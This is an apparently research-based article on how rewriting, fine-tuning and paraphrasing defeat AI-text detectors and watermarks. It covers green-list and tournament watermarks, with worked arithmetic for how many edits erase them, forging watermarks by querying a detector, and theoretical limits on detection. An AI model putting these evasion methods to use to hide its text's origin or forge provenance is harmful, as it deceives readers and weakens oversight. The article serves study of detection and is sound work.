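| Literary passages, fine-tuned ChatGPT | 3% | 0% |

The two experiments used different models and kinds of writing, so only comparisons within each experiment are reliable. Detailed instructions lowered Pangram's detection rate by ten percentage points, and fine-tuning lowered it by 94. Pangram flagged none of the human-written passages, so it had not simply become less likely to flag literary prose.

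The fine-tuned ChatGPT also makes HIP's failure on GPT-4.1-nano harder to explain. OpenAI doesn't release ChatGPT's weights, so it must have been fine-tuned through the company's service, as GPT-4.1-nano was, yet its signature almost disappeared. The size of the model or the amount of text by a single author may matter. The task was also different, because Chakrabarty and colleagues had the model write new passages, whereas HIP has to rewrite text that already carries an AI signature.

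Chakrabarty and colleagues then showed pairs of passages, one human and one AI, to 28 readers with creative-writing degrees and 516 other college-educated readers, without saying which was which. The reported odds imply that the trained readers chose the prompted AI passage less than 30% of the time, both for likeness to the author's style and for quality. When the AI passage came from the fine-tuned model, they chose it 74% of the time for style and 58% for quality. The general readers had already preferred the prompted AI passages to the human ones for quality, and they preferred the fine-tuned ones by even wider margins.

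Nobody asked these readers to guess which passage a machine had written, so the study doesn't show whether an expert would still have recognised the fine-tuned prose. But the more confidently Pangram identified a prompted passage as AI-written, the less likely the trained readers were to choose it. After fine-tuning, this effect largely disappeared. Clichés and other measured features of style accounted for only about 16% of the original effect, which again suggests that a list of bad phrases captures a small part of what distinguishes AI prose.

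Fine-tuning can also defeat detectors without making text more human. In *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection*, Pedrotti, Papucci and colleagues (2025) trained two small open models on roughly 7,000 pairs of texts, each consisting of a BBC news article and the model's own article under the same title. They used direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred text in each pair more likely relative to the other, and the preferred text was always the human one. At a 5% false positive rate, the MAGE classifier caught nearly all of the original Llama model's articles, but only 6% after one round of training. The detection rate of RADAR, whose developers had trained it against a paraphraser, fell less, from 93% to 62% at a 1% false positive rate.

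Pedrotti and colleagues then measured 18 features of the new articles, such as sentence length and the proportion of nouns. On 13 of them, the retrained Llama was further from the human articles than the original Llama had been. A statistical test on the full set of linguistic features separated its text from human text just as well as before. Retraining had evidently made the model's style less like what the detectors associate with AI, but had not made it match human style. Choosing training pairs that differed most on selected features brought the overall profile somewhat closer to human writing, but most detectors still failed.

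A detector trained on the same kind of text can sometimes still identify a model's output after the model is retrained. Pedrotti and colleagues trained a RoBERTa classifier on articles from the original models. It could no longer recognise the retrained Llama's news articles, but it still identified almost all of the retrained Gemma's. It also remained nearly perfect on scientific abstracts from either model after one round of training.

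Paid raters saw a human article and an AI article side by side and had to pick out the AI one. Most were right between 40 and 60% of the time, both before and after the training, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing. The retrained Llama became somewhat easier to spot and Gemma harder. The raters were native English speakers recruited online, and they did not have to be users of AI for writing, so their results are weak evidence of how experts like those Russell and colleagues studied would do.

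### What happens to facts and quotations

Public leaderboards for humanizers measure how close a rewrite stays to its source with a similarity score for the whole text, which barely changes when a number or name is altered. Wang and colleagues instead wrote a program that lists the numbers, names and quoted passages in a source and looks for each one in the rewrite. Their November 2026 audit found at least one alteration in 35 to 65% of the documents that contained such details. It also shows which details are most at risk.

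The October source texts contained 56 numbers, 23 names and 15 quoted passages. Each tool changed or dropped between 2 and 13 of the numbers and up to 8 of the names. No tool kept more than 4 of the quotations word for word. Humanizers are designed to reword text, but rewording a direct quotation makes it false. Six of the 15 quotations were statements by named people in news articles, where the exact words matter most.

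A humanizer can keep most of a text's numbers and names. Wang and colleagues also ran an open humanizer on passages from American federal agencies that contained many of both, and it lost less than 3% of the numbers and about 1% of the names. But it reworded at least 12 of the 18 quotations, most of them statements by named people, despite its instruction to leave quotations unchanged. A writer using such a tool would have to restore every reworded quotation by hand.

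The audit's program wrongly flags some alterations and misses others. When a second AI system reviewed a sample of 31 flagged alterations, it agreed with 26, and no person checked the results. The program misses errors when the original value still appears somewhere in the text. For example, one source advised athletes to rest for two or three days before an event, and the rewrite told them to take it easy the day before. The program counted the number as preserved because it matched the 2 to "a second ride" elsewhere in the text. The actual loss of accuracy could therefore be higher or lower than the published rates.

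### Tells and marker words over time

Tells also change when providers replace their models, even if no one rewrites the text. In the articles that Russell and colleagues collected, 19 of the 30 by GPT-4o and 21 of the 30 by Claude included someone called Emily or Sarah. The newer o1-pro tended to name real people, so a reader looking for those two names would have missed its articles. Wikipedia's guide describes a similar shift in tone, from the open enthusiasm of GPT-4 to the subtler positivity of newer models.

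New signs of AI writing appear as old ones fade. In October 2026 the guide's list of the most common signs in new Wikipedia text included leftover formatting code, disclaimers about the availability of sources, and vague statements of connection. For example, a recent model may write that sources identified someone "as being associated with leadership" of a company when the person was its chief executive. Providers may have deliberately trained away some of the older habits, but a new model's style can also change as a side effect of other training, and the guide's editors see only the resulting text.

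Writers change their habits too, and this distorts estimates of how much published text is AI-written. Researchers can't examine every article for its origin, but they can count marker words, such as "delve", that chatbots use much more often than people do. If they know how often the word appears in human text and in AI text, they can estimate the share of AI text in a collection:

AI share = (observed rate − human rate) / (AI rate − human rate)

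Suppose "delve" appears in 1 of every 1,000 human abstracts and 41 of every 1,000 AI abstracts. If it appears in 9 of every 1,000 abstracts in a journal, the estimated AI share is (9 − 1)/(41 − 1), or 20%. Suppose the true AI share doubles to 40% the next year, but writers have heard that "delve" is associated with AI and delete it from most of the AI drafts that contain it, leaving it in only 11 of every 1,000 AI abstracts. The observed rate falls to 5 per 1,000, so the estimate halves to 10% even though AI use has doubled.

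The opposite error, an overestimate, occurs when people pick up chatbots' vocabulary. Wikipedia's guide cites research that found AI's influence in human speech, including podcasts, as early as 2024. If the human rate in the first year had been 3 per 1,000 instead of 1, the observed rate would have been 10.6 and the estimate 24%, although the true share was still 20%. Researchers can correct for new models by measuring the AI rate again on fresh output. This correction doesn't account for words that users delete before they publish, because the fresh output still contains them.

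## Does rewriting remove a watermark?

Removing a watermark is harder than deleting a suspicious word like "delve", because nobody without the key can tell which words carry the watermark, so a writer has to change much of the text. In tests published in 2026, replacing some words with synonyms sometimes left enough of the watermark to detect, but a full paraphrase by a chat model hid nearly all watermarks of the usual kind, which influence one word at a time. Watermarks that depend on the meaning of whole sentences survive paraphrasing better, but they take more computation and still fail on many texts.

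### The green-list watermark

Much research on text watermarks builds on a method that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues introduced in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the model picks a token, the software hashes the previous token to get a number that looks random but is always the same for that token. The software uses this number to split the model's vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. A provider can keep the lists secret by adding a key to the hash.

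In the simplest version, the model may pick only green tokens. This damages the prose, because "Obama" nearly always follows "Barack" but would be on the red list half the time. The practical version adds a small bonus to the score of every green token before the software turns scores into probabilities. The bonus makes the model more likely to pick a green token when several words fit, but it is too small to matter when one word is almost certain, so the model writes that word even if it is red.

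The test needs only the text, the hash function and the key. The software works out both lists again at each position and counts the green tokens. Someone who writes without knowing the lists will use green tokens at about their share of the vocabulary, which researchers call γ (gamma). For a text with T tokens, of which G are green,

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would predict, and the denominator is the typical size of a chance fluctuation. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text when z is above 4, which happens by chance in about 3 of every 100,000 texts without a watermark.

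The watermark was tested on 200-token news-style passages from OPT-1.3B, a small open model, with half the vocabulary marked green. The passages contained 159.5 green tokens on average, compared with 100 expected by chance, and the test detected the watermark in 98.4% of passages. It mostly missed passages where the model had little choice of words, often because the model was repeating memorised text.

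### Tournament sampling and Claude's watermark

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, which Google uses in its Gemini chatbot and on which Claude's watermark is based. The software holds a knockout tournament among words the model has already proposed, instead of giving favoured words a bonus.

A hash of the secret key and the last four tokens gives every word in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round. The software draws candidates according to the model's probabilities, so a likely word can enter several times. It sorts the candidates into pairs, and the one with the higher score for that round advances, with ties settled at random. The last word left becomes the next word of the text. Three rounds require eight candidates. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, because each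 one adds some evidence, though later rounds add less.

Suppose that in a single round the model gives "overcast" and "grey" a probability of 1/2 each, and the key gives "overcast" a score of 1 and "grey" a score of 0. "Overcast" wins unless both candidates are "grey", so its chance rises to 3/4. After different preceding words, the scores may favour "grey" by the same margin or favour neither. Averaged over all possible scores, each word still has a probability of 1/2, but in 62.5% of cases, rather than 50%, the winner's score is 1. The detector recomputes the scores and averages them over the whole text. For unmarked writing, this average is close to 0.5.

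If the model had been certain of "grey", both candidates would have been "grey" and the round would have left no trace. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence about Newton's *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica". Both kinds of watermark therefore need places where more than one word would fit. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger models tend to be more certain of the next word, and that training on human feedback can narrow the choice further. So post-training, which gives chatbots many of their recognisable habits, may leave fewer places for a watermark.

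Because the tournament preserves the model's probabilities on average, readers shouldn't notice the watermark. Google compared nearly 20 million Gemini responses with and without it, and the thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates differed by 0.01 and 0.02 percentage points, well within what chance would produce. Dathathri and colleagues also describe a stronger setting that makes the watermark easier to detect but lowers the quality of the text.

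Raschka explains in *How Claude’s Text Watermarking Works* that watermarking happens after the model has computed its probabilities. A provider can therefore add a watermark to an existing model without retraining it.

### Why one edit spoils several words

Both methods recompute which tokens to favour at every position from the tokens just before it. If they favoured the same tokens throughout, anyone with enough of the model's output could find them by counting. The drawback is that when someone changes a token, the detector uses the wrong lists or scores for the tokens that follow, which then match the key only by chance.

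The loss of evidence grows quickly with the number of preceding tokens in the hash. Suppose an editor changes one token in five at random. With one preceding token, a position keeps its evidence only if that token and the one before it are both unchanged, which happens in 0.8², or 64%, of cases. With four preceding tokens, five in a row must be unchanged, and the share falls to 0.8⁵, or 33%. Edits clustered in a few sentences remove less evidence because they leave long stretches untouched.

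Such losses weaken detection, as the green-list formula shows. With γ = 0.5, a 200-token text that is 75% green has 150 green tokens where chance predicts 100, so z = 50/√50, or about 7.1. If a rewrite leaves 30% of the pattern intact and the other 70% of tokens are green only half the time, the green share falls to 0.3 × 75% + 0.7 × 50%, or 57.5%, and z falls to about 2.1, well below the threshold of 4.

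| Pattern left intact | Green tokens | z for 200 tokens | Tokens needed for z = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 7.1 | 64 |
| 30% | 57.5% | 2.1 | about 711 |
| 10% | 52.5% | 0.7 | about 6,400 |

A longer text can make up for a weaker pattern, but halving the pattern's strength quadruples the length needed. Detection takes about 530 words when 30% of the pattern is intact and about 4,800 when 10% is, which is far more than most letters, essays or news articles contain.

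Watermarks are harder to detect in factual writing, especially in short passages. If half the tokens in the same 200-token text had been names, figures and fixed phrases that left the model no choice, only 62.5% of the tokens would be green. The z-score would be 3.5, so the test would miss the text even before any rewriting. After a rewrite that left 30% of the watermark pattern, the detector would need about 2,800 tokens.

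Light editing is a much smaller threat to long texts with many free choices. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a text of 1,000 green tokens, of which someone changes 200. An editor who didn't know the lists would produce about 200 red tokens, leaving z near 19. An editor who knew the lists and made the most damaging changes could produce at most 400, and z would still be 6.3.

### What paraphrasing did in tests

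*VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a green-list watermark that lets an organisation check its own documents without showing them to the provider. Its detector identified 99.4% of unedited 200-token watermarked passages at a threshold meant to flag only one human text in 100,000. The paper also tests how well this watermark and five others, including two versions of Kirchenbauer's, survive editing.

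The test used 500 watermarked answers to everyday questions, written by a small open model. One edit replaced 30% of eligible words, such as nouns and verbs, with synonyms. With enough text, VOW and three of the other watermarks remained detectable in more than 85% of cases, at a nominal false positive rate of 1%. The other two edits were paraphrases by GPT-3.5 Turbo and the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna. After either paraphrase, VOW's detection rate fell below 10%, and none of the watermarks remained reliably detectable. As the arithmetic predicts, a version of VOW that used one preceding token kept the most signal after Luna's paraphrase, and a version that used four kept almost none.

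SynthID-Text was not part of that test, and results for it vary a good deal. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026) reports that in WaterPark, an earlier benchmark, SynthID-Text's detection rate fell from 99.8% to 49.8% after moderate paraphrasing. One pass through ChatGPT brought the detection rates of all ten watermarks in that benchmark below 30%.

Tamim and Khan's own results look even worse, but they are weaker evidence. When a small model paraphrased texts with detectable watermarks, the watermark became undetectable in every paraphrase for two green-list methods and in 58 of 59 for SynthID-Text. However, their detectors had recognised only 5 to 9 of the 30 original texts for each method, so each figure comes from many paraphrases of a few texts. The detectors were already close to failing before any paraphrasing, since they missed at least 70% of the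 watermarked texts.

The results in *Vaporizer* (Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) appear more hopeful. *Vaporizer* tested three watermarks against nine kinds of edit, including word swaps, synonyms, translation into another language and back, and automatic paraphrasing, on texts from 100 prompts. The watermarks were SynthID-Text, Unigram, which uses the same green list at every position, and one that encodes a cryptographic signature in the text. Every edit destroyed the signature in every text. Against the other two, the most effective edit was a paraphrase by a model called Pegasus, which removed Unigram's watermark from only 23% of texts and SynthID-Text's from 14%.

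Those last two figures greatly understate how often rewriting removes a watermark, because Ng and colleagues counted a watermark as removed only if the text's watermark score fell below a threshold close to the average for unmarked text. By that standard, roughly half of all texts that never had a watermark would count as having one.

The average scores are more informative. For SynthID-Text they were 0.563 with the watermark and 0.501 without it. Judging by the spread of the unmarked scores, a threshold with a 1% false positive rate would be about 0.522. Synonym replacement lowered the average to 0.510, so it probably hid the watermark in most texts, although Ng and colleagues counted only 11% as successes. Translation into another language and back left averages of 0.526 to 0.530, just above that threshold. The Pegasus paraphrases, supposedly the strongest attack, averaged 0.538, though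 their scores varied much more. Word-level edits lowered the scores more on average, perhaps because they were spread through the text and so broke up more of the four-token runs that the detector needs.

### Watermarks based on meaning

Semantic watermarks use the meaning of a text, which a paraphrase can keep while changing the words. They represent meaning with embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The watermark in *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder, 2026) still influences one token at a time, but it calculates each token's bonus from the meaning of the token and of the preceding words. "Grey" and "overcast" would get similar bonuses, so replacing one with the other would preserve some of the evidence. A small change in the preceding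 words also changes the bonus only slightly, whereas an ordinary hash gives a completely new result. In the paper's comparison, this watermark had the highest detection rates after translation.

Other methods mark whole sentences. SemStamp, an early example, uses the previous sentence to decide which region of possible meanings counts as green. The model then writes versions of the next sentence until one falls in that region. A reworded sentence usually keeps roughly the same meaning, so it tends to stay in its region. But paraphrasers also split and merge sentences. The detector then works from a different previous sentence and checks the next one against the wrong region.

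Li, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *AliMark*, found that most GPT-3.5 paraphrases changed the number of sentences. Their watermark does not depend on the previous sentence. Its key is a long secret string of zeros and ones, divided into blocks of eight, with one block for each sentence in order. The model drafts 64 versions of each sentence, and the software keeps one whose embedding most closely matches that sentence's block.

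The detector extracts the bits from a suspect text and looks for the best alignment with the secret string, allowing for missing or extra sentences. It also tries merging each pair of neighbouring sentences and splitting each sentence in two, in case this restores the original sentence boundaries. It keeps the highest score. Unmarked text gets the same number of attempts, but its bits are random, so rearranging them should make little difference to its score.

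The table shows the share of watermarked texts that each method detected at a 1% false positive rate. Li and colleagues used OPT-1.3B to continue 500 opening sentences from a collection of texts about books.

| Watermark | Unedited | Pegasus, sentence by sentence | DIPPER | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 100% | 1% | 0.2% | 0% |
| SynthID-Text | 100% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| SemStamp | 91% | 66% | 20% | 17% |
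| PMark, the best earlier method after GPT-3.5 | 97% | 83% | 27% | 29% |
| AliMark | 100% | 94% | 56% | 60% |

AliMark roughly doubled the best earlier detection rate after a GPT-3.5 paraphrase, and it detected 67% of texts when the allowed false positive rate was raised to 5%. It did less well with another small model and a collection of web text, where it detected 29% to 60% of paraphrased texts at a 1% false positive rate. GPT-3.5 is now several years old, and Li and colleagues did not test AliMark against a current model.

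The extra robustness also takes more computation, because the software writes 64 drafts of every sentence, although it can share much of the work between them. When Li and colleagues allowed only eight drafts, detection after a GPT-3.5 paraphrase fell from 67% to 30% at the looser setting. An improved version of SemStamp took about twelve times as long to generate text as Schäfer and colleagues' token-based method.

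Sentence-level watermarks also need the model to have a choice of several sentences with different meanings that would all suit the text, whereas a token-level watermark can use two words with the same meaning. A model translating a contract doesn't have that choice. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026) reports that methods such as SemStamp perform poorly on translation tasks even before anyone paraphrases the result.

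*Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026) trained a model to follow watermarking instructions in the user's request. After three rounds of paraphrasing, its three types of watermark still had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.87. Summarising a text and expanding it again did more damage to two of the types, reducing the AUROC of one to 0.60. The AUROCs after paraphrasing seem to contradict the bleak results for paraphrasing, but they are a poor guide to how many texts a strict test would catch. In Li and colleagues' experiment, SynthID-Text had an AUROC of 0.905 after the Pegasus paraphrase, yet the detector caught only 6% of the texts at a 1% false positive rate.

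### What this means for Claude's text

Anthropic's account is broadly consistent with these experiments. The company expects light editing to leave at least part of Claude's watermark in place, and a complete rewrite that replaces every word to remove it. It adds in its help pages that heavy editing, paraphrasing, translation or mixing with other writing can leave no detectable watermark. It gives no detection rates for any of these cases.

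A rewriter probably doesn't have to replace every word to remove a watermark. Raschka says that Claude's watermark uses the four previous words, the same number of tokens as in Dathathri and colleagues' experiments. If so, changing one token in three at random would leave only about 13% of positions with both the token and the four before it unchanged. Anthropic suggests that a completely rewritten text may no longer count as AI-generated, which is reasonable when a person has rewritten it but much less so when another model has.

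A model that rewrites or translates a text can add its own watermark as it removes the old one. If a model with OpenAI's watermark thoroughly rewrites an article by Claude, Anthropic's test will probably be negative, while OpenAI's may be positive. Anyone with access to only one of the tests could easily draw the wrong conclusion about how the article was written.

Text rewritten by an open-weight model, which people can download and run themselves, has no watermark if the model doesn't add one. Google has released SynthID-Text for such models, and Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* announced its inclusion in a widely used software library. But the watermark is added by the software that picks each word, and the person running the model can turn that step off.

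*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) therefore builds the watermark into the model itself by altering the weights of its last layer, so the preference for certain words remains whatever software the user runs. At a 1% false positive rate, the test detected at least 99% of unedited watermarked text. But the developer has to keep the original weights secret, so the method can't be applied to models that are already public. Users also often compress or retrain the models they download. Bakshi and colleagues cite earlier research in which no existing watermark for open models stayed detectable after such changes, but they found theirs harder to remove by retraining than previous ones.

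### Robustness and forgery

Making a watermark harder to remove can make it easier to forge. Unigram uses one "green list" of favoured words at every position, so changing a word doesn't affect its neighbours, and editing one token in five leaves 80% of the pattern intact. But because the list is the same in everything the model writes, someone with a large sample of its output can work out much of the list by comparing word frequencies with those of ordinary text. They can then remove the watermark or add it to text that the model never wrote.

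Using more preceding words makes the list much harder to learn, because each combination of words appears less often. It also makes the watermark more fragile, as calculated above. Luan and colleagues chose two preceding tokens for VOW as a compromise.

Puccetti describes a spoofing attack in which someone changes a few words of a genuinely watermarked text. The attacker doesn't need to know the lists. A detector that tolerates more editing will accept more of these altered texts.

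Someone without the key can also forge a watermark if they have access to the detector. Luan and colleagues did this by using the detector's results to choose words, making 1,000 texts for each of three green-list watermarks. All of the texts passed the test for VOW and one of Kirchenbauer's versions, and 90% passed for the other. The forged VOW texts had an average perplexity of 5.7, compared with 5.2 for text with a genuine watermark, so they were only slightly less predictable.

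The attack works only if the detector's answers reveal how individual words score, and it takes hundreds of queries for one text. A provider that can read submitted texts could look for and block long series of nearly identical queries. VOW rules out that defence because it hides the texts from the provider to protect the privacy of whoever submits them.

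## Can detection recover, or is there a limit in principle?

Rewriting weakens both detectors and watermarks. Their developers can adapt, but mathematical results show that there are limits to how far they can recover. No detector can separate AI text from human text if AI and people produce the same texts equally often, and under certain assumptions an attacker can eventually remove any watermark. These results don't show how close current systems are to the limits. The best commercial detector has caught most of the humanized text in several tests, while others have missed about half of it. Some newer humanizers evade nearly all detectors.

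### A ceiling for every detector

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that the overlap between AI and human text limits the AUROC of any detector. They measure the overlap with total variation distance (TV), which compares how often two sources produce each possible text. Suppose the only possible replies to a message are "Thanks", "Thank you" and "Many thanks". People send them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and a model generates them 40%, 30% and 30% of the time. The differences are 10, 0 and 10 percentage points, and TV is half their sum, or 0.1. A TV of 0 means the sources are identical, and a TV of 1 means no text could come from both.

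TV is also the most that the two sources' chances of producing a text from the same set can differ. The texts that a detector flags are one such set, so its true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. In the example, the best detector flags "Many thanks", which accounts for 30% of the AI replies and 20% of the human ones. Whenever TV is 0.1, a detector with a 1% false positive rate can catch at most 11% of AI texts.

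AUROC is the area under a graph of the true positive rate against the false positive rate, drawn in a square with sides of length 1. Because the first rate can't exceed the second by more than TV, the graph never enters a triangle in the top left corner whose two equal sides have length 1 − TV. Subtracting that triangle from the square gives the bound:

AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

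For TV = 0.1, the bound is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, little better than guessing. This is only an upper limit, and the best detector for the three replies has a lower AUROC of 0.565.

A detector can catch 90% of AI texts while wrongly flagging 1% of human ones only if the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of AI and human text is at least 0.89.

The theorem holds for any two sources, but it doesn't give the TV between real AI and human writing. Sadasivan and colleagues predict detection will become harder because they assume better models write more like people. Their evidence for this is thin. In an artificial language with three-token texts, larger networks came closer to the source they were imitating. Larger versions of GPT-2 also came closer to human web text, but the researchers made TV measurable by merging the whole vocabulary into five groups, which discards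 most of the differences between texts. GPT-2 is also a base model. Xu and colleagues found that post-training makes a model's text easier to tell from human writing, so a more capable chatbot isn't necessarily harder to detect.

A detector's results can show that TV is large but not that it is small. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, Pangram flagged 97% of the literary passages from prompted models and none of the human ones, so the TV between those two kinds of text was probably at least about 0.97. Pangram missed nearly all of the fine-tuned model's passages, but this doesn't prove that their TV from human text is small, because another detector might detect differences that Pangram didn't.

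### One essay by an unknown writer

The bound compares AI text with a single source of human text. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) objects that no such source exists, because a novelist, a schoolchild in an exam and a scientist writing in a second language produce very different prose. A general-purpose detector has to work for all of them.

In *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, Garland (2026) applies this to a university that has one essay from a student and doesn't know how that student normally writes. Suppose the university promises that no student will face a false positive rate above 1%. The share of AI essays the detector catches is then at most 0.01 plus the total variation distance (TV) between AI text and the writing of the student who writes most like it. If that TV is 0.05, the detector catches at most 6% of AI essays, even if every other student writes nothing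 like a chatbot.

The university might instead limit only the average false positive rate. Suppose one student in ten writes within a TV of 0.05 of AI text. A detector that catches 80% of AI essays must then wrongly flag at least 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.05), or 7.5%, of all human essays.

Garland chose these numbers as illustrations, and nobody has measured the real ones. Comparing AI text with a large pool of student essays wouldn't provide them, because pooling averages out individual habits. On average, individual students' writing is at least as far from AI text as the pooled writing is, although some students may be much closer. The limit still shows that a better model of typical human writing can't protect every unusual writer. A university can escape the limit only by collecting more evidence, such as drafts or earlier work by the same student.

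### More text from the same source

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) respond to the bound by pointing out that an investigator often has more than one text. Someone who suspects that a program runs a social media account can examine hundreds of its posts. Each post adds a little evidence, so the total variation distance between what a human and a program would write, measured over the whole collection, rises towards 1.

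Suppose 55% of AI posts and 45% of human posts have some feature, such as a closing question, and the posts are otherwise alike. The TV for a single post is 0.1. An investigator who counts the posts with the feature would get roughly these results:

| Posts from one account | AUROC | AI accounts caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.92 | 38% |
| 400 | 0.998 | 95% |

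The number of texts needed grows in proportion to 1/TV². If TV fell to 0.05, the investigator would need about 1,600 posts to match the table's result for 400.

In one of Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 with one text to 0.97 with two from the same source. That gain is suspiciously large, because a second independent text could have raised the AUROC to about 0.96 at most if the classifier had already been making the best use of one. Some of the gain therefore probably came from how they trained or tested the classifier. In another test, paraphrasing lowered an older OpenAI detector's performance by about 15%, but the detector still did better on longer passages.

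The calculation in the table assumes independent texts, which means that once the source is known, one text gives no further clue about the next. Real texts often aren't independent. If the account's owner has saved an instruction to end every post with a question, all 400 posts have that feature for the same reason, and together they are no better evidence than one. Sentences in an essay are also dependent, because they share a topic and a style. Chakraborty and colleagues' theorem for dependent sentences requires more text the stronger the dependence. Schnell notes that lengthening a text can't make the best possible detector worse, but won't necessarily bring the detector's error rate down to zero.

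The texts must also come from one source. Thirty essays from a class don't meet this condition, because some students may have used a chatbot and others not. A single account may also mix human and AI posts. A theorem in *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) covers AI text that is partly human-like. If half the text is human-like, the theorem's guarantee requires four times as much text as it would if none were.

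Finally, the sources must not change while the evidence accumulates. *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* (Ponde, Das and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who uses samples of a particular person's writing to guide repeated rewriting. At each step, a program picks a sentence at random and replaces it with another phrasing, chosen according to a language model's scores. The samples determine how strongly the program favours high-scoring phrasings.

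Ponde and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the total variation distance (TV) between the rewritten text and the person's own writing shrinks exponentially with the number of changes the program attempts. In their simplest case, for a 20-sentence text where the program accepts half the proposed changes, about 240 attempts bring the TV between the rewritten text and the program's target below 0.05. But the target matches the person's writing only if a single number can describe how that person chooses among phrasings. Real writers are surely more complicated, so the theorem describes what an ideal imitator could do.

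### Can an attacker remove any watermark?

Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that their bound need not limit the detection of watermarked text. A watermark can make the total variation distance from human text large even when the prose reads as human, and someone with the key can measure the difference. Detection then depends on whether a determined attacker can remove that difference.

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark strong if no attacker with limited computing power can remove it without seriously reducing the text's quality. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible if the attacker can judge whether a changed text answers the original request as well as before, and can also make small random changes of a certain kind. These changes must preserve quality often enough, and repeating them must eventually be able to lead from one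 good answer to practically any other.

At each step of the attack, a small model replaces a few words and a judge compares the result with the previous version. The attacker keeps the change if the quality has not fallen, and otherwise tries another. The text gradually moves through the set of good answers, and after enough steps the final version no longer depends on the original. The attacker never used the watermark's key, so the final text matches the key only as often as any unmarked text would. A test with a 1% false positive rate therefore misses about 99% of such texts.

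The rewritten text only has to be as good an answer as the original. It does not have to keep the same meaning, so a student's essay could end up with different arguments as long as it would get the same grade. This would suit someone who wants any passable essay, but not a company that needs a contract to keep its terms.

Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on 200-token news passages from Llama-2-7B, a small open model. The average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for Kirchenbauer's green-list watermark and from 8.2 to 1.5 for Unigram. GPT-4 only slightly preferred the originals to the attacked versions. The attack also removed a third watermark.

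*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct reply to the claim that detection has a limit in principle. It tested whether an attacker can erase a text's origin through repeated edits and reliably judge whether those edits preserve its quality. The researchers took two answers to the same request, edited one of them up to 1,000 times, and asked language models which answer the result came from. The models, with stronger ones settling the hardest cases, were right in all 4,555 tests, so the edits had not erased the text's origin. The models used to judge the quality of the edits were also unreliable, and the best one scored 77% on a standard accuracy measure when compared with human verdicts.

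On average, the attacks removed the watermark from 26% of texts. Human reviewers then found that most of the successful attacks they examined had damaged the text, which lowered the estimated success rate to about 10%. Harel-Canada and colleagues also object on theoretical grounds that it may be impossible to turn one good story into another step by step without producing bad versions along the way, because those versions would mix two incompatible plots.

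These averages make watermarks look safer than they are, because they include attacks that nobody would choose. One of the three watermarks survived every attempt to remove it by changing one word at a time. Rewriting one sentence at a time removed a different watermark from 75% of texts, or an estimated 49% after the quality review. The estimates also rest on only ten volunteer reviewers and at most 20 texts for each combination of watermark and attack.

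A text can also lose its watermark long before its origin becomes unrecognisable, because a reader can recognise a story even after every sentence has changed. In tests by Luan and colleagues, one paraphrase by a chat model made most watermarks undetectable. Harel-Canada and colleagues therefore show that a random walk of edits is an inefficient attack, but not that watermarks survive ordinary paraphrasing. Both groups also recognise that better models would be better judges.

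The impossibility result doesn't rule out weaker watermarks that survive limited editing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these could still help developers keep AI text out of training data and make casual cheating less convenient. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) proves that such a watermark can survive edits to a fixed share of the text if the model has enough freedom in choosing words, although the guaranteed share is very small. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (2025) notes that Zhang and colleagues' theorem doesn't specify when removal will occur. It gives a definite limit for watermarks that encode a string of bits, which is that none can both survive and avoid false positives once edits have effectively randomised more than half of the bits.

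### Training a detector on humanized text

The theory allows for much better detectors wherever the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text remains large. In *DAMAGE*, Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025) studied 19 humanizers and paraphrasing tools to try to build a better detector. All three work for Pangram, which sells a detector, so the results come from a vendor.

The tools were sorted into groups by quality. The worst inserted invented citations, strings of question marks or meaningless phrases, while the best kept the tone and level of the original. Even the best usually made the writing worse. GPT-4o preferred the rewritten text to the original in 26% of comparisons for the best group and 3% for the worst.

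Masrour and colleagues then trained a 12-billion-parameter language model as a detector. They ran both human and AI documents through the better humanizers and labelled each by its original author. Because humanized text could have either label, the detector had to rely on traces of the original that survived the rewriting. They tested it on student essays, many by people writing in a second language. The table shows the share of AI essays caught at a 5% false positive rate.

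| Detector | AI essays | Humanized AI essays |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 94% | 28% |
| GPTZero | 99.7% | 60% |
| Their detector, trained without humanized text | 100% | 96% |
| DAMAGE, trained with humanized text | 100% | 98% |

The special training improved detection only slightly in this comparison, because the ordinary detector already did well. At the detectors' default thresholds the gain looks much larger, from 73% to 97%. But the false positive rate also rose, from 0.3% to 3.4%, so much of that gain came from flagging more text overall. Adding text from the low-quality humanizers to the training data raised the false positive rate to 6%.

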